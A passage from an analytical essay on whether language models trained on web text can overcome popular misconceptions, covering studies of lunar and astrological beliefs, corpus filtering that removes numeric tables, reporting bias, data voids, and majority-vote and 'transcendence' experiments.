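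Researchers have measured drinking in great detail but have hardly tested whether everyone needs eight glasses of water a day. A model trained on all these studies would still have to recognize that most of them address a related but different question.

### The moon and the stars

Researchers have often studied whether the full moon affects human behavior. By the mid-1980s, James Rotton and Ivan Kelly could combine 37 studies of the moon and behavior, and Kelly, Rotton and Culver (1986) reported no reliable link between the two.

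Migliorini, Maffulli and colleagues (2025), in *No influence of moon phases on emergency trauma admission*, examined 53,594 patients who came to the trauma emergency department of a hospital in Aachen, Germany, from 2018 on. They compared the number of patients each day with the percentage of the moon that was lit, which they took from a U.S. Navy website. The correlation was −0.03, so the moon accounts for less than a tenth of one percent of the day-to-day variation in patient numbers, and the tiny trend was towards fewer patients when the moon was brighter. They did not adjust for weekends or public holidays, which affect accidents far more, but full moons fall on every day of the week, so their effects should mostly cancel out over six years.

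The spreadsheet turned an indirect record into a direct one by matching the hospital's tables to the Navy's. The finished article includes that matching, which a model trained only on the two sets of tables would have to do itself.

Some studies do find a full-moon effect. Gokcen, Yilmaz and Tig (2026), in *Does “transylvania effect” oversway emergent psychiatric presentations?*, counted 4,488 psychiatric emergencies at a Turkish hospital over almost nine years. They found significantly more at full moon than while the moon was waning, but they also found more at new moon, which is not part of the popular belief. They had divided the patients into five diagnostic groups and the month into eight phases, so a rise could appear by chance in any of forty combinations.

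Earlier findings of a lunar effect have a poor record. The University of Washington's *Emergency Room Calls/Emergency Room Visits/Hospital Admissions*, a list of moon studies, includes a 2004 study of 447 cases of gastrointestinal bleeding that found more admissions on days with a full moon. Margot's *No Evidence of Purported Lunar Effect on Hospital Admission Rates* reviews the errors behind such claims, and a reanalysis of the bleeding data found no lunar effect. *Assessment of effects of moon phases on hospital outpatient visits* describes Finnish research on about 2,600 suicides that found a link with the full moon only among women under 45, in winter. Researchers who divide their data into enough subgroups will usually find an effect in one of them. The moon's supposed effects have been measured many times, and the difficulty for a skeptical reader is judging which measurements to trust.

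Astrology has also been tested. In 1985 the physicist Shawn Carlson published a double-blind experiment in *Nature* in which astrologers received a person's birth chart and three personality profiles, one of which belonged to that person. The astrologers expected to pick the right profile at least half the time, but they did so only about a third of the time, as they would have by guessing. Critics have since disputed Carlson's statistics.

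The sociologist David Voas tested astrological compatibility using records collected for other purposes. He checked the birth dates of some ten million married couples in the 2001 census of England and Wales and found that people with supposedly compatible star signs did not marry each other unusually often. Slightly more couples than expected shared a sign, which Voas attributed to mistakes on the forms, such as people entering their own birthday for their spouse. Without that explanation, astrologers could have taken some encouragement from a very large and apparently solid record.

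Some astrological claims are harder to check. In their test of popular misconceptions, Lin and colleagues count a claim as false if it holds only within a system of belief, and they give "Libras have friendly personalities" as an example. A psychologist could compare Libras with other people on a friendliness questionnaire, but an astrologer could reply that the sun sign is only one part of the chart and that each person's chart is different. Each such qualification makes the claim harder to test by measurement.

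### Archives instead of logs

Nobody can run a trial on the past, so for errors about history the grounded text is whatever people wrote down at the time.

The popular belief that Napoleon was short is an error about something that was measured. The doctor who performed his autopsy in 1821 recorded his height as a little over five feet two inches in French units. A French inch was about 2.71 centimeters, compared with 2.54 for an English one, so Napoleon was about 168 centimeters tall, or five feet six in English units. That was slightly above average for a Frenchman of the time. A reader who doesn't convert the units will take the measurement as evidence that he was short.

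Many people also believe that medieval Europeans thought the earth was flat. The evidence against this comes from medieval scholars' writings. Johannes de Sacrobosco's *On the Sphere*, a standard university textbook from the thirteenth century, argues that the earth is round, and Thomas Aquinas uses its roundness as a stock example of something that scholars can prove in more than one way. Such books are grounded text about what scholars believed, whether or not they are good evidence about the planet. They reveal much less about peasants, who left almost no writing. If the popular belief is about most medieval people rather than educated ones, there is little evidence to check it against.

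Other historical errors concern things that left no direct trace. Marie Antoinette probably never said "Let them eat cake", but nobody kept a log of her conversation. The best evidence is that Jean-Jacques Rousseau attributed the remark to "a great princess" in a part of his *Confessions* that he wrote when Marie Antoinette was still a child in Austria. A reader who knows both dates can work out that the story is older than her reign, though that doesn't prove she never repeated it.

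### Crime, immigration and other people's opinions

Governments measure crime constantly, but the public still gets the trend wrong. In most of the years Gallup has asked since the early 1990s, a majority of Americans said there was more crime in the country than a year earlier. The FBI's violent crime rate fell by about half between 1993 and 2022. That rate is based on police figures, which are a flawed record of crime, but the government's survey of victims showed an even larger fall. The public was right in some years, such as 2020, when murders rose sharply, but it was badly wrong about the period as a whole.

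People also overestimate the share of immigrants in their country, even though census tables give the correct figure. In a 2014 Ipsos MORI poll, Americans guessed on average that immigrants made up 32 percent of the population, when the true figure was about 13 percent. Italians guessed 30 percent when it was 7.

Such errors may affect a language model less than they seem to. People tend to overestimate small shares of almost anything and underestimate large ones, so some of the gap reflects how they handle percentages when questioned. Someone who tells a pollster "about a third" has probably never written that figure down, and an error that appears mainly in survey answers gives a model little false text to imitate. But people do write general complaints that the country is full of immigrants, and those contain no number to check.

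The skeptic has a stronger case when the errors are about what other people privately think. In an anonymous survey, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues asked young married men in Saudi Arabia whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. The great majority said yes, but most of them underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers then told some of the men the true figure, and those men were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. In 2022, Bursztyn and David Yang reviewed dozens of similar studies and found that such misperceptions are widespread.

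Before the researchers asked, very little text could have corrected the Saudi men's mistake about what other men thought. If men keep an opinion to themselves because they think it is unpopular, what they write in public will make it look unpopular, and each new reader will make the same mistake. Large public surveys ask about private attitudes in many countries, but they rarely ask people to guess what others answered, so the mistake often goes unrecorded.

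### The cases by grade

The table sorts the cases by the best evidence that anyone has published on them.

| Popular belief | What people checked | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar makes children hyperactive | Behavior after sugar and after a placebo | Direct record |
| Shaving makes hair grow back thicker | Hair growth after shaving | Direct record |
| The full moon fills emergency wards | Daily patient counts matched to the moon | Direct record once someone has matched them, indirect before |
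| Compatible star signs marry more often | Birth dates of married couples in a census | Direct record once someone has matched them, indirect before |
| Napoleon was very short | His body, at autopsy | Direct record, in misleading units |
| Medieval scholars thought the earth was flat | Their textbooks | Direct record |
| Crime in the United States keeps rising | Police figures and a survey of victims | Direct record from the survey, contaminated record from the police |
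| Immigrants make up a third of Americans | The census | Direct record |
| Everyone needs eight glasses of water a day | Water turnover, diet surveys and a few trials | Indirect record |
| Turkey makes people especially sleepy | Tryptophan in different meats | Indirect record |
| Marie Antoinette said "Let them eat cake" | The date of an earlier version of the story | Indirect record |
| Reading in dim light ruins the eyes | Mostly expert opinion | Corrective testimony |
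| Nails grow after death | Expert opinion and general physiology | Corrective testimony |
| A broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck | Nothing | Corrective testimony |
| Few other men support women working | Nothing, until researchers ran an anonymous survey | Nothing before the survey, direct record after it |

More than half of these beliefs can be checked against a direct record, so the first premise, that popular errors concern things nobody measures, looks wrong for famous errors. But someone chose these cases, and famous errors are an unusual sample of popular errors.

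### How an error gets on a list

An error can appear on a list of popular errors only after someone has judged it to be an error. Lin and colleagues gave each of their 817 questions a set of true and false answers and a supporting source, such as a Wikipedia page. When they gave 250 of these to a person with internet access and suggested spending about two minutes on each, that person answered only 6 percent falsely. The corrections were evidently easy to find. A popular error that nobody had corrected could not have been in the test, because there would have been no source to cite.

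People also correct some kinds of error more readily than others, and researchers prefer questions they can answer. Suppose there are 1,000 popular errors, of which 400 concern things that are easy to measure and 600 don't. If someone has corrected half of the first group and one in twenty of the second, a complete list of known errors will contain 200 measurable ones and 30 others. A reader of the list would think that 87 percent of popular errors concern measurable things, when the true figure is 40 percent.

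In general, if $M$ and $U$ are the numbers of measurable and unmeasurable errors, and $c_M$ and $c_U$ are the shares of each that someone has corrected, the ratio on the list is

$$\frac{M_{\text{listed}}}{U_{\text{listed}}} = \frac{M}{U} \times \frac{c_M}{c_U}$$

A list of popular errors includes only the ones people have corrected. A list with 200 errors about measurable things and 30 about things nobody measures could come from 800 errors of the first kind, corrected 25 percent of the time, and 200 of the second, corrected 15 percent of the time. Other totals and correction rates would produce the same list. To tell them apart, we would need to know what share of each kind people have corrected, which requires knowing how many errors they have missed.

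In the 1970s most doctors and patients blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. No list of medical myths from that decade would have included this belief, because it was standard medicine. In the early 1980s the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall linked ulcers to a bacterium, and "stress causes ulcers" now appears on lists of popular errors. A model trained only on text from 1975 would have repeated the belief, and nobody testing it then would have marked the answer wrong.

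Because of this selection effect, the table doesn't refute the skeptic's premise. Errors about things nobody has measured rarely become famous as errors, so the examples of sugar, the moon and Napoleon's autopsy can't show that popular errors mostly concern things people have measured.

But the skeptic will have trouble finding examples to support this defense. Showing that a particular belief is an unmeasured error requires showing that it is false, and a good way of doing that usually leaves a record. The exceptions are beliefs that general knowledge is enough to reject, like the one about mirrors. These do support the skeptic, but a model already has the knowledge to reject them and lacks only a reason to use it.

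A popular error can go uncorrected because nobody has made the relevant measurement yet or because no measurement is possible. In 1975 nobody had found the cause of ulcers, but a biopsy could reveal the bacterium. The claim that a broken mirror brings bad luck is too vague for any instrument to test. Further research will shrink the gap in the training text only if most uncorrected errors are like the one about ulcers, and even then it won't help a model trained today.

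Researchers can estimate how many popular errors remain undiscovered by choosing beliefs to test before knowing which are true. Vreeman and Carroll started this way, with statements they had heard and half believed. All seven failed, which suggests that they picked ones they already had some reason to doubt. They also say their review was not systematic. In 2013, a team led by the physician Vinay Prasad came closer by going through ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where they found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of them, or 40 percent, the practice was no better than what it had replaced, or worse. Until those articles appeared, most of the text on these practices would have favored them.

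That figure can't be generalized to all popular beliefs. Researchers tend to test practices that someone already doubts, and all 363 were testable, so the sample leaves out the beliefs the skeptic cares about most. Still, the figure makes it hard to believe that we already know of nearly all the errors. The skeptic could collect common beliefs that nobody has checked and record a model's answer about each before paying for the measurements. The Saudi survey suggests that this is possible even for private opinions. It would not help with beliefs too vague to measure, where the premise is safe mainly because no evidence could count against it.

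## Whether measurements reach the training text

The skeptic's second premise is that measurements rarely reach the training text. For the nightly patient counts behind the Aachen study of the full moon to reach it, the hospital would have to post them online, and a crawler (a program that saves web pages in bulk) would have to find them. The software that turns pages into plain text would have to keep the table, and the developer's filters would have to let it through. Measurements drop out at every step, and tables of numbers drop out far more often than sentences about those numbers.

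### Publication and access

Hospitals seldom post their nightly counts, partly to protect patients. The public usually sees only an article about the counts, and researchers are less likely to publish one when they find no effect. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues searched medical journals for 74 antidepressant trials registered with the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. They found 37 of the 38 trials that the agency considered positive. Of the other 36, only three had appeared as failures, 11 had appeared as successes, and 22 had not appeared. Such selective publication makes popular errors harder to correct, because the result that refutes one is usually a finding of no effect. Tests of famous beliefs may reach the public more often, since journalists like to report findings such as the full moon having no effect.

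A published article may be behind a paywall. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its training data, collected 238 million PDF files for its Olmo 3 models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), its crawler follows websites' instructions to crawlers and doesn't bypass paywalls. Commercial developers can pay for access, as Microsoft did in 2024 with the owner of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis. Journals also tend to leave abstracts free to read, and an abstract can report that sugar made no difference to children's behavior even if the tables are paywalled.

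Databases are a bigger obstacle. Many statistical offices ask visitors to choose a year and a region from a form before showing any figures. A crawler that only follows links will save the form without the figures.

### Turning pages into text

Web pages are written in HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, and developers use a program called an extractor to pull out the words. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three extractors used to build large open corpora. One of them, jusText, looks for blocks of ordinary sentences and generally removes tables. Trafilatura keeps tables but can lose the contents of the cells, and resiliparse sometimes runs neighboring columns together.

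The researchers gathered web pages containing data tables, ran each extractor on them, and trained seven-billion-parameter models on a mixture that was one-fifth table pages. They then tested the models on questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for trafilatura and 1.6 percent for jusText. A model trained on none of these pages, but on twice as much text overall, scored 1.1 percent.

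Each question came with its table, so the scores measure how well a model reads tables, not how many facts it learned from them. But a model that can hardly read a table it is given probably didn't learn much from the tables in its training text. The choice of extractor made little difference on standard language tests, so a developer who looked only at those would not have noticed the problem.

Scientific articles often come as PDFs, which developers increasingly convert to text with a model that transcribes an image of each page. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) lists dense tables and charts among what such models still get wrong. OCRia-1's developers generated artificial pages of tables and charts for training, because long tables are hard to find in real collections and hard to transcribe accurately.

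*Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts from the source files of papers. It keeps tables that contain text but removes supplements, where researchers often put their most detailed results, and errata, where they correct their mistakes.

### Filters that remove numbers

Developers throw away most of the web pages they collect, and many still filter pages with rules that DeepMind wrote in 2021 for its Gopher model. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists these rules. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average word length of three to ten characters. More than 80 percent of the words must contain a letter, and the page must include at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Other rules limit symbols, bullet points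 and lines that end in an ellipsis.

Suppose a hospital posts a table in which each row gives a date, the number of patients and the share of the moon that was lit, such as "12 March 2021 147 98%". Only one of these five words contains a letter, far below the required 80 percent. The table also has none of the eight common words. A page with a full year of 365 rows would need about 5,500 words of ordinary prose to pass, while a page with twelve monthly rows would need only about 180. Gopher's rules therefore exclude the full record but allow a short summary in an article.

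Such rules exist because pages full of numbers are mostly useless for learning language. Li and colleagues' first search of the web for data tables turned up clothing size charts, forum landing pages and empty calendars. DeepMind's researchers found that small models predicted text in several standard collections much better after training on filtered pages.

Later pipelines have kept these rules or added stricter ones. *FLUX* (2026) uses Gopher's limits on word counts and letters, and also rejects any document in which more than 15 percent of the characters are digits. About half the characters in the hospital's table are digits. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) describes a rule in Dolma, an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, that deletes every line that doesn't end in a period, question mark, exclamation mark or quotation mark. Table rows usually end in a number, so this rule can remove a table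 even from a page that is kept.

Some rules also affect prose about measurements. *mOSCAR* (2024), a multilingual corpus of web pages with images, excludes any block of text that contains more than one date or more than two signs such as "<" and ">". This rule would remove a paragraph that reports three results in the usual scientific form, "p < 0.05". *SWEb* (2024), a Scandinavian corpus, omits documents with few letters and digits because these are mostly data tables and "not relevant without additional context."

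The looser filter used for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 24 trillion tokens, would still reject the hospital's table. The filter rejects a page if more than 60 percent of its words lack letters, unless a classifier labels the page as mathematics or code. In the hospital's table, 80 percent of the words lack letters.

### What remains in an open corpus

Few developers of leading commercial models publish the make-up of their training text, so the best evidence comes from open corpora. The table compares the mixture on which the Allen Institute pretrained Olmo 3 with an older version of Dolma. The Dolma breakdown comes from *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025). A dash means that the corpus has no separate source of that kind, although its web pages may include such text.

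| Type of text | Dolma v1.6 | Olmo 3's pretraining mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 81.1% | 76.1% |
| Academic papers and documents | 2.3% | 14.5% |
| Code | 13.4% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | – | 2.6% |
| Reddit | 2.9% | – |
| Books | 0.2% | – |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Academic text makes up about six times as large a share of the newer mixture, which contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Most of the academic text comes from the PDFs. The developers dropped PDFs that were more than 30 percent tables or more than 20 percent numbers. This rule would probably exclude a hospital's statistical yearbook but keep an article about a clinical trial that has a few tables among thousands of words of prose.

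The prose in such an article is also grounded text, as long as the researchers report their results honestly. The skeptic's second premise is therefore right about raw records, such as nightly counts and individual census returns, but too strong for published results. A model's training mixture could easily include a report that researchers found no link between the moon and emergency visits, but not the numbers behind it. The model would then have to rely on the report, since it could not check the researchers' arithmetic.

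The percentages don't show how many documents are relevant to a particular error. If only one obscure trial has tested a belief, the corpus may contain a single article on that trial, or none if the article is behind a paywall.

### Results in unfamiliar words

Even when a result survives in the training text, a model may have trouble connecting it with the belief it refutes. A parent asks whether cake makes children wild, while a trial report compares "sucrose" with "aspartame" on scales of behavior and cognition. The report may never use the words "sugar high", so it is even easier for a model to treat it separately from the parent's question, as it can with hospital tables and forum posts about the moon.

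Some developers now rewrite papers to make them easier for language models to learn from. In *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a language model first repairs articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, and arXiv, a repository of scientific papers. It removes reference lists and fixes broken formulas, but is meant to leave the content unchanged. A model then fills in what expert authors leave out, because the developers think text written for experts is hard for a model to learn from.

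This rewriting could bring a finding closer to the words people use to ask about it, but it could also weaken the finding's connection to the measurement. If a scan has garbled a number or a "not", the rewriting model has to guess what belongs there, and it may guess what people usually believe. The record would then be contaminated, like the police figures on burglary. *daVinci-LLM* gives no sign that this happened, but it would be hard to detect without comparing the rewritten papers with the originals.

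Other choices favor text that explains things to ordinary readers. Olmo 3's developers trained a classifier to score web pages for quality, using chatbot conversations and answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, as examples of good text. They then repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times. A clear article claiming that sugar makes children hyperactive should do well under this system, as should an equally clear article correcting that error.

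The developers used 100 billion tokens of selected text in a short second stage of training. About 5.9 percent was question-and-answer text made from Reddit, 3 percent was similar text made from Wikipedia, and 5 percent was science PDFs. A model may therefore be trained on a fact again in the form of a question, but only if the fact was in the text from which the questions were made.

### Facts that people seldom state

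The pipeline can't recover a fact that nobody wrote down, and people leave out much that seems too obvious or dull to mention. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Most bananas that people see are yellow, but in Google's collection of digitized books the phrase "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". A model that used only the frequencies of these two phrases would estimate that about 81 percent of bananas are green.

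In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models inherit this bias. They asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colors, and averaged the ratings into a color distribution for each object. They found a single typical color for 198 objects, such as carrots, and a few typical colors for 208, such as apples. The other 115, such as cars and shirts, could be almost any color.

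The books showed the bias. A color word came directly before an object's name in 5.6 percent of mentions if the object had one typical color, and in 20.3 percent if it could be any color. For objects with one typical color, the color that most often came before the name was the right one only 43.9 percent of the time.

The researchers then gave models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa sentences like "Most bananas are ..." and compared the probabilities of the eleven colors. They tried several wordings and kept the best result for each object, which favored the models. Even so, on single-color objects the best version of GPT-2 was right 40.4 percent of the time and the best version of RoBERTa 42.9 percent, so neither beat the simple count of phrases. Models that had also trained on images did better.

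A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran the test on much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* They used a single wording, sometimes preceded by five worked examples. With the examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM chose the most typical color for 64.9 percent of all objects and GPT-3 for 63.1 percent, compared with 36.3 percent from counting phrases. On single-color objects, GPT-3 reached 82.3 percent and PaLM 80.8 percent.

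| Model and size | All objects, five examples | Single-color objects, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 58.2% | 73.2% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 64.9% | 80.8% |

As PaLM grew, its answers agreed more with people's judgments and slightly less with the counts from books. The five examples helped a great deal. Without them, the largest PaLM was right about only 53 percent of single-color objects. The examples were about other objects and can't have taught it the color of a carrot, so it must have learned more about colors in pretraining than its answers showed without them.

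The models in both studies are now several generations old, and neither study establishes how the larger models did it. The counts came from books and covered only phrases of two or three words. Liu and colleagues point out that the models may have picked up colors from longer passages, or learned that writers use "most" differently from a bare adjective. Even so, the 2022 results are good evidence against a simple version of the skeptic's view, that a model can only repeat the most common phrase.

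Findings about color are weaker evidence about popular errors, because color is an easier case. People who write "green banana" are not claiming that bananas are usually green. They mention the color because it is unusual, and other passages about ripening or peel imply that yellow is normal, so the text is incomplete but consistent with the truth. By contrast, people who write that sugar makes children hyperactive state the error outright, and often say it is true of most children.

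The second difference is that nearly everyone knows what color a banana is. Paik and colleagues used people's judgments as the correct answers, so a model could get a perfect score by learning what people believe. With a popular error, learning what people believe would lead the model to the wrong answer.

Reporting bias can also help create an error. Suppose one night in five is busy on a hospital ward, regardless of the moon's phase. Nurses mention the moon online after 10 percent of busy full-moon nights, but after only 1 percent of quiet ones. Of all their posts about full-moon nights, 71 percent will then describe a busy night, even if every post is accurate. To correct for this, a model would need the number of quiet nights that went unmentioned, which the missing table would have shown.

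### Data voids and web search

Some topics have hardly any reliable text. Researchers call such a topic a data void, a term Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd used in writing about search engines, which return whatever they can find when good sources are missing.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) used the idea to explain why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian disinformation. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33 percent of their answers. NewsGuard suspected "grooming", in which someone floods the web with false stories so that chatbots will absorb them.

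Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Britain and four in Switzerland, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim, and 34, or 8 percent, cited a Pravda site. Three of the questions were general ones on topics that mainstream journalists have covered thoroughly, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and no answer to these cited a Pravda site. Of the 34 answers that did, 14 were to NewsGuard's five questions and 20 were to five detailed questions that the researchers had modeled on stories found only on Pravda sites.

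The researchers concluded that the citations come from gaps in reliable coverage, since successful grooming should have affected general questions too. That seems reasonable for the citations, although three general questions is a small sample. Gaps in coverage explain the false answers less well, because only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, and the other 17 false answers must have had some other basis. The researchers call the study preliminary and say they can't rule out that chatbots made some claims up.

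The two explanations can both be true. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. An article in Lawfare argues that a story repeated across enough fringe websites can fill such a void.

Data voids differ from most famous popular errors, because plenty of reliable text exists about sugar and the moon. They are more like errors that nobody has yet corrected, such as the belief about ulcers in 1975. But the false text in a void may be scarce too. A story that appears on two obscure websites may have little effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens, whereas a search engine can find it if somebody asks the right question.

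The Kremlin study is weak evidence about pretraining because, according to its *Additional methodological details appendix* (2025), every chatbot had built-in web search that it could trigger on its own. Search adds documents to the prompt without changing the network's weights. It can supply a trial report that a filter removed from the training text, or a Pravda story that pretraining never included. The results also depend on how the question is worded. A parent who asks how to calm a child after a sugar high will probably get pages that treat the sugar high as real.

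## Whether many voices or better sources can correct a shared error

The skeptic's third premise is that, without grounded text, only reasoning from other knowledge could correct a popular error. Testimony that contradicts the error could also correct it, but a model would need some way to pick it out. In the earlier full moon example, the documents that deny the effect would lose a simple vote by ninety to ten. But voting does correct many other errors, and a model might also learn to give some sources more weight than others.

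### When a majority is right

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose 101 sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, which has the probability

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k} p^k (1-p)^{101-k}$$

If each source is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time, but that falls to about 2 percent if each source is right only 40 percent of the time. Adding more sources would push these figures towards 100 and zero percent.

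A majority of sources can be unreliable even if each source is right 60 percent of the time on average. Suppose each source is right 70 percent of the time on three quarters of all questions, but only 30 percent of the time on the remaining quarter, where most people believe the same wrong thing. Each source is right 60 percent of the time overall, but the majority is right about 75 percent of the time instead of 98 percent, because it gets nearly all the questions in that last quarter wrong.

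Whether the sources are independent also matters. If 101 web pages all copied their answer from one article, a vote among them would be only as reliable as the article.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, gives the usual explanation of why crowds do well, which is that people make partly independent errors, and averaging cancels those errors while keeping any signal people share. Averaging keeps a shared error for the same reason. Douven also warns against confusing weakly correlated errors with a spread of opinions. The Americans whose guesses of the immigrant share of the population averaged 32 percent no doubt gave very different figures, but most must have erred in the same direction, so averaging did not remove the error.

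A language model can take something like a vote among the documents it learned from. Pretraining pushes its probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. Whoever runs the model can then set a temperature $\tau$, which sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the software picks a token. The adjusted probability of an answer $y$ is

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

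At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.1, a true answer's probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.98 if it has a single rival at 0.4. If the true answer starts at 0.4 and the error at 0.6, the true answer's probability falls to about 0.02.

### Learning from imperfect sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a vote among many players' moves can make a chess model stronger than everyone it learned from. They trained small models to predict the next move in human games. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, reached a rating of about 1500 when they played at a temperature near zero, which makes a model almost always choose its most probable move. A weak player often plays sensibly until one bad blunder, and if different players blunder differently, the most common move in a position is usually a decent one. A model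 trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of variety in its training games.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea on facts. They built a knowledge graph, a network of entities, such as people and countries, linked by facts. They took its structure from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones so that no model could know the facts beforehand. Then they created simulated experts, each with its own copy of the graph, and corrupted some of the facts in each copy by replacing an entity with another of the same type, such as one country with another.

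The experts wrote paragraphs about one entity at a time, in sentences of the form "The [relation] of [entity] is [entity]." The researchers trained GPT-2 further on these paragraphs. To test it, they gave it each true fact without the last entity and counted how often it supplied the right one.

In one experiment, each expert knew a random 20 percent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model gave the right answer more than 80 percent of the time when it always chose its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

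A model can learn a lot from sources that are wrong 80 percent of the time if their errors are scattered. About 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer to any particular question, while the other 80 spread their votes across the wrong ones. If there are 200 possible wrong answers, each gets less than one vote on average. But if 25 of the mistaken experts had all read the same false story, their answer would beat the truth by 25 votes to 20, even though three quarters of the experts gave other answers.

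Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so their errors may not cancel out. A model might still do well if people write mostly about what they know.

Suppose a doctor is right about 90 percent of medical questions and 50 percent of legal ones, and a lawyer the reverse. Each is right 70 percent of the time overall. If the doctor writes 80 percent of the medical text and the lawyer 80 percent of the legal text, a model that reproduces what it reads will be right 82 percent of the time on both subjects. If each writes half of the text on each subject, the model will be right 70 percent of the time, no better than either writer. If each writes 80 percent of the text on the other's subject, the model will be right 58 percent of the time.

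For two sources $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_a(x)$ is how often source $a$ is right about question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ is the share of the text on that question that $a$ wrote. For the doctor and the lawyer who mostly keep to their own subjects, the product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both kinds of question. It is zero if they write equally about everything.

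To test this, the researchers divided the graph into 5,000 areas of knowledge and gave each expert different strengths. An expert who was right about a share $s$ of the facts in an area wrote down each fact there with probability $\alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1$, experts never write about areas where they know nothing, and at $\alpha = 0$ they write about everything equally. The researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the graph. Its accuracy improved as experts kept more closely to what they knew.

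But the experts in this experiment still seem to have received their false facts randomly and independently, so it did not directly test a shared misconception. Suppose instead that some people know the truth about a fact, and everyone else believes the same falsehood and knows nothing about that area. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the ignorant write about it a fifth as often as the informed, so the truth appears more often than the falsehood only if more than one person in six knows it. At $\alpha = 0.99$, about one person in a hundred is enough.

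Parents who believe in sugar highs write about them freely, and they far outnumber the researchers who have run trials on sugar. A mistaken belief probably becomes popular partly because people who have never checked it like to pass it on. The tendency for writers to know their subject should therefore be much stronger for questions about contract law or cryptography, which few people discuss unless they know something about them.

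Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model could answer questions that no single expert could. If one person knows which country a singer was born in and another knows that country's capital, neither may be able to name the capital of the country where the singer was born. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on single facts and on 80,000 examples that combined two facts from the same expert's area. They then asked it to combine facts from different experts' areas.

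The model knew nearly all the single facts but was right only 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a shortcut that didn't combine facts. Rephrasing the facts in more varied ways during training raised the model's score to 37 percent. When the model could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60 percent right.

A model can therefore know both facts needed for an answer and still fail to combine them, at least without writing anything down. Answering the question about the full moon similarly requires combining a hospital's counts with a lunar calendar. The experiment's task was easier in one respect, because its experts wrote no false facts, whereas the popular answer about the full moon contradicts what the counts and calendar show.

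### Random errors and consistent ones

When the simulated experts erred at random, the correct answer got more votes than any single wrong answer. In Krestnikov's mathematical problems, each correct solution was paired with one wrong solution, so a vote would be a tie. The correct solution still received 59.0 percent of the probability when the errors were random, but only 48.8 percent when they followed a single false rule.

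A plausible explanation is that correct solutions to different problems follow the same rules, so learning to predict one helps with the next, while random errors have nothing in common. A false rule that applies to every problem is as useful for prediction as a true one. Krestnikov designed the experiments around a similar idea, but he now says he has not measured the mechanism, and he has withdrawn several claims from an earlier version.

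Most of the trouble came from how he scored the models. He compared the right solution with one wrong solution at a time and counted how often the right one was more probable. Suppose the error on a problem can take ten forms, and a model copies the frequencies in its training text. It gives the right solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, so the right solution wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for truth. When he went from one false rule to two, the right solution won 79 percent of these comparisons, up from 47 percent, but its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent.

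He therefore no longer claims that models resist a false system more strongly when it is more complicated. He has also withdrawn the claims that the preference for truth appears at every model size and that consistent errors push the truth below half. The 48.8 percent figure fell slightly short of half mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, which makes them more probable.

The results on frequency are the most relevant to popular errors. With two random errors for every right solution, the right one made up a third of the solutions but held 44.9 percent of the probability. With four random errors, it made up a fifth of the solutions but held 36.1 percent of the probability.

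The results were very different when the error was consistent. The model favored the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent when 80 percent did. These comparisons are fair because a single rule gives only one wrong solution to each problem.

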